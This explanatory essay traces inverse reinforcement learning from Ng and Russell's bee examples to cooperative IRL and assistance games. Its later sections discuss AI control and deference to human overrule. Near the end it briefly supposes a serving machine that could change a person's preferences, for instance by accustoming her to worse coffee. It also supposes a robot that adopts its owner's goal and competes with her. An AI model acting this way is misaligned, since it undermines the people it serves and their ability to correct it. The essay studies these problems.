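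Observers can also be wrong about which options the agent has, as with the bee that seemed to dislike wind but actually couldn't fly into it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that this kind of error can be catastrophic. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) makes a more general point in a review of travel research: a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the modeller left out of the state. A bee that is still learning also has no fixed policy to observe. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies that case and notes that earlier work on modelling imperfect people assumed their policies stay the same.

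Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't infer both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single set of data, even by preferring the simplest combination. For example, a bee that maximises the reward (0, 1) behaves exactly like one that minimises (0, −1), and neither description is noticeably simpler.

Some errors in the model matter less than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a softmax expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. This guarantee doesn't cover a deterministic expert, the kind Ng and Russell started with.

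An experiment could identify the clumsy bees. If the experimenter doubles the advantage of choosing B, a softmax bee's mistakes should fall from 10% of choices to about 1%, while a clumsy bee's will stay at 10%.

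## Was the recovered reward an explanation or a goal to adopt?

A scientist can treat a recovered reward as a hypothesis about why an agent acts as it does and test how well it predicts what the agent will do next. An engineer who gives the reward to a machine as an objective can judge it by what happens when the machine pursues it.

Suppose a household robot sees its owner make coffee every morning. If it infers that she wants coffee, it can predict that she will go to the shop when the jar is empty. But it would be a mistake for the robot to adopt her reward as its own objective, because it would then try to get coffee for itself and might compete with her for the last cup.

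Some applications need the recovered reward only for prediction. Arora and Doshi distinguish creating an agent with an expert's preferences from predicting another agent's behaviour. One of their examples of prediction is an intruder that learns a perimeter patrol's preferences and route in order to get past it. If the intruder adopted the patrol's reward as its own goal, it would guard the perimeter instead of trying to get past the patrol.

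### The case for explanation

In 1998 Russell asked which reward function an agent is optimising, which assumes that the agent already has one. His and Ng's biological examples only make sense if the recovered reward is an explanation, since a biologist who wants to know how a bee weighs nectar against wind has no machine to train. Neither does an economist who wants to know what a bus company's manager thinks a breakdown costs. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also mentions finding the reward "being optimized by a natural system".

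Scientists were already explaining behaviour in this way, usually with rewards they had devised themselves. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng cite work from the 1980s that explained primates' limb movements by assuming that the animals minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A short formula accounted for complicated movements. Abbeel and Ng refer readers to the 2000 paper for related examples, including some from economics.

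Russell has since described the method in these terms. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he says the key idea is that if a reward function can define an objective concisely, inferring one can explain behaviour concisely. In slides for a talk, he called the inferred function "a succinct explanation for what the other agent is doing". But he wrote both when he was already working on the control of AI, so they are weak evidence of what he thought in 1998.

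### The case for a goal

The abstract of the 2000 paper also proposes using inverse reinforcement learning "to acquire skilled behavior", and lists this use first. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, Ng and Russell call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The word "task" doesn't fit the bee, since nobody assigned it one. A definition of a task is for whoever has to do it next, and robustness and transferability matter most to a learner that will work in slightly different conditions.

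Parts of the paper's method also suit this purpose better, such as its preference for rewards that create wide gaps between good and bad actions, and its test of how well a policy trained on the recovered reward performs.

Later accounts emphasise different uses of inverse reinforcement learning. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list "scientific inquiry" and apprenticeship learning as separate motives, and place bees and songbirds under the first. Rawat and Rust describe the field's goal as building capable agents when nobody can write down the right reward. They borrow an example from Christiano and colleagues, in which it is unclear what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

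Ng and Russell probably meant the recovered reward to be both an explanation of the expert's behavior and a goal for a machine to adopt, and in 2000 they had little reason to choose. If an observer recovers the expert's exact reward and a machine then takes over the expert's job, the same function can be used to predict the expert and to train the machine. The distinction matters when the recovered reward is wrong or the machine's role differs from the expert's. Abbeel and Ng addressed the first problem in 2004, and Russell and others addressed the second in 2016.

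### Is a task reward the same as a person's values?

Abbeel and Ng's main example was driving on a highway. A driver keeps a safe distance from other cars, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, maintains a reasonable speed, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down how much each of these matters. They report that engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves as they want, much as designers of control systems did in 1965.

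In another footnote, they suggest that the true reward people maximise when driving is perhaps "our personal happiness". Happiness is very hard to write as a function of the car's position and speed, so the weights on lanes and distances serve as a stand-in that works on ordinary trips. The weights capture the driver's trade-off between speed and safety, but a car that adopts them has no information about why she is making the trip or when she would give it up.

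In a 2020 podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell gave an example of what is missing. A passenger who asks for a ride to the airport doesn't want to get there no matter what. If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, she doesn't want a 200-mile detour that gets her there an hour after her flight has left. A human driver understands this without being told, but a reward inferred from normal trips would not include it, because the bridge was always standing on those trips.

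So adopting a task reward is much less than adopting a person's values, and a car that only has to stay in its lane doesn't need those values. But even a reward inferred from everything a person does might be a bad goal. Kasenberg, in *AI Ethics*, argues that inverse reinforcement learning can't be the only way to learn moral norms because people don't always do what is right. Suppose the coffee drinker's doctor has told her to stop after two cups, and she usually has four. A good explanation of her behaviour has to predict four cups, but even a perfect prediction can't settle whether the robot should make the fourth.

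### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop of the 2000 paper's trajectory algorithm, which uses each guessed reward to find a new policy to compare with the expert's. But they chose each reward to maximise the expert's smallest lead over any of these policies, whereas Ng and Russell maximised the total lead. They also limited the sum of the squared weights to 1, which makes the problem a quadratic programme instead of a linear one. The algorithm stops when no permitted reward puts the expert ahead of every policy found so far by more than a small amount, ε, and then returns the list of policies.

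Suppose a bee starts at patch A on every trip. On half its trips it flies to B and stays there, and on the other half it flies to C and stays there. With γ = 0.9, its average discounted feature totals for A, B and C are 1, 4.5 and 4.5. If the first rival is a policy of staying at A, the algorithm proceeds like this:

| Round | Rivals on the list | Guessed reward at (A, B, C) | Best policy for that reward |
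|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay at A | (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41) | B and C tie; suppose the solver picks B |
| 2 | Stay at A, fly to B | (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82) | Fly to C |
| 3 | Stay at A, fly to B, fly to C | None puts the bee ahead of all three | Stop |

The machine can now toss a coin at the start of each trip to decide whether to fly to B or C. Its feature totals exactly match the bee's, so it collects as much reward as the bee, whatever the true weights are.

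The guessed rewards are intermediate steps in calculating a way of behaving, and they are of little use for anything else. The round 1 reward is a rescaled and shifted version of (0, 1, 1), which is a natural explanation of this bee's behavior, but the algorithm replaced it in round 2. The round 2 reward makes B, where the bee spends half its trips, no better than A, which it always leaves. Neither reward is the machine's goal, since the coin determines where the machine flies.

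Abbeel and Ng proved that the method works with a limited amount of data. How many trajectories are enough depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. For the three-patch bee, their worst-case bound is about 2,900 trajectories for a 95% chance of losing at most 1 unit of value, when no policy could collect more than 10. If the true reward also depends on something missing from the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the size of the missing part.

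The guarantee doesn't require the expert to be optimal either. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding". A machine can therefore match a driver whose habits no sensible reward explains, though it may then drive as badly as she does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* credits Syed and Schapire with showing in 2007 that a learner might even outperform the human. This is possible if the designer knows, for instance, that collisions are bad. A policy that causes fewer collisions and otherwise matches the driver is better, however much each collision matters.

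Many researchers adopted the new aim. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) reported that most recent algorithms were designed less to recover the actual reward than to find a policy close to the demonstrated behaviour.

But if the reward hardly matters, why infer it instead of copying the expert's actions? Abbeel and Ng answer that a car can't simply repeat a recorded drive, because the traffic is different every time. They also repeat, almost word for word, the claim that a reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task.

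Their guarantee supports only part of this. It covers new traffic if the transition probabilities already describe how traffic varies, but it doesn't cover a changed environment. If frost kills the flowers at B, the coin-tossing machine will still fly there on half its trips. To do better, it would have to plan again with a reward, and the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the right one.

### What Russell remembers about control

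The coffee problem arises for a robot that shares a house with its owner, but not for a car that replaces its driver. Russell began thinking about machines like the household robot long after 1998.

In the 2017 interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell said he had been a "straightforward techno-optimist" in his youth. By 1994, when his textbook came out, he could see that people might have trouble controlling machines smarter than themselves. He argued by analogy that, from a gorilla's point of view, it was probably a bad idea for its ancestors to produce humans. But gorillas didn't design humans, and he recalled that he didn't yet have a good understanding of exactly why people would fail to keep control.

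By 2017, Russell had described the danger of a very competent machine with an objective whose solution people turn out not to like. Because inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding objectives, his 1998 question can look like an early attempt to deal with this danger.

Russell's own recollections suggest otherwise. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he recalled realising on the Paris metro in 2014 that the purpose of AI should be to improve the overall quality of human experience. That left the question of how machines would know what people want. A few months later, he was discussing inverse reinforcement learning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting at the German foreign ministry when he saw that machines could use it to find out, and he said "that was where the two things came together".

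If Russell had posed the problem in 1998 to keep AI under control, the problem and AI control would have been linked from the start. He gave his recollection years later, and people tend to remember their discoveries as tidier than they were. Neither interview explains how he arrived at the question in 1998. Still, his recollection agrees with the abstract of the 2000 paper, which doesn't mention control.

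### A robot that doesn't want coffee

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) starts from the obvious plan of having a robot watch a person, learn her reward function and then behave according to it. The paper identifies two flaws in this plan, the first being that "we don't want the robot to want coffee".

Suppose the recovered reward is 1 when the agent has coffee and 0 otherwise. If the robot adopts this reward, "the agent" means the robot, which is then rewarded for having coffee itself. The substitution is harmless for a car, a helicopter or a chess program, because the machine takes the expert's place. In the kitchen, the person and the robot are both present, and the reward has to keep referring to the person.

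Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot a single fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Watching her make coffee changes the robot's estimate of her reward, and therefore its actions, but not its objective. The recovered reward is again a hypothesis about someone else, as it was for the biologist, but now a machine acts on it for that person's benefit.

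"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward at each step. The reward depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

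This lets the robot treat degeneracy as uncertainty about the reward, keeping every reward that explains the behaviour instead of using heuristics to pick one. A robot that has seen its owner drink only coffee can't tell whether she likes the taste or just wants caffeine, but it can offer her tea and find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot has no further chance to learn, its best policy is to maximise the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

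Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people overrule it. In an example from Quanta Magazine, Robbie the robot is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel room. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will agree only when the value is positive. This happens 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, so asking is worth 18. A robot that had adopted +10 as the room's definite value would have no reason to ask.

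The example assumes that Harriet knows what she wants and that answering questions is no burden to her. If she might be wrong, or had to answer enough questions, the advantage of 8 could disappear.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley now calls these situations assistance games (CHAI, 2022). The new name fits because inferring the reward is only a means of helping the person.

### When the person knows that the robot is watching

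The second flaw in the obvious plan is Ng and Russell's assumption that the expert acts optimally, as if nobody were watching. This is reasonable for a foraging bee, which isn't trying to teach its observers. But a person teaching a robot to make coffee should explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, rather than just make the coffee efficiently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees that choice and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

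Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she were alone, she would make two staples. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. If it started out thinking all values equally likely, its average estimate would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples. If she instead makes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| She makes | Value to her | The robot makes | Value to her | Total |
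|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever 51 is more than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which holds for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Acting alone, she would be willing to make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

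So the best way to teach a robot that expects expert behaviour may be to depart from that behaviour. The robot then explains the behaviour slightly wrongly, estimating θ as 0.5 instead of 0.49, but the error leaves the person teaching it better off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way.

They also tested the idea on a simulated grid with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then inferred the reward using Ziebart's maximum-entropy method and acted alone for the second half. In their example, an expert demonstration goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else, while a demonstration designed to teach visits both good areas. Robots given teaching demonstrations collected more of the true reward and inferred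 it more accurately.

The teaching demonstrations worked best when the robot expected the person to be somewhat inconsistent. If it expected perfection, many different rewards would lead to the same path, and she could not show which one was hers. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her.

Real people may teach less skilfully than these simulated ones, which were programmed to account for how the robot would interpret them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show how to calculate the best pair of policies for the two players, but acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow hers. By 2022, CHAI could report only "first forays" into assistance games with real people.

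### Serving preferences that can change

*We need a field of reward function design* questions whether learning what a particular person wants right now, and then wanting the same thing, is real progress on the risks of superintelligent AI. The coffee example answers part of this, since the robot doesn't come to want coffee for itself. But when the person wants the world to be a certain way, such as having a clean kitchen, the robot acts the same whether it serves her or shares her goal. If what she wants right now is a bad idea, the robot will help her do it unless it has learned that she also wants to be stopped.

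Russell raised a related difficulty in his conversation with Carroll. He thought the hardest conceptual part of his programme was the gap between an idealised person with stable, consistent preferences and real people, whose preferences change. A biologist's hypothesis about a bee doesn't change the bee, but a machine that serves a person may be able to change what she wants. It could satisfy her by learning to make better coffee or by gradually getting her used to worse coffee.
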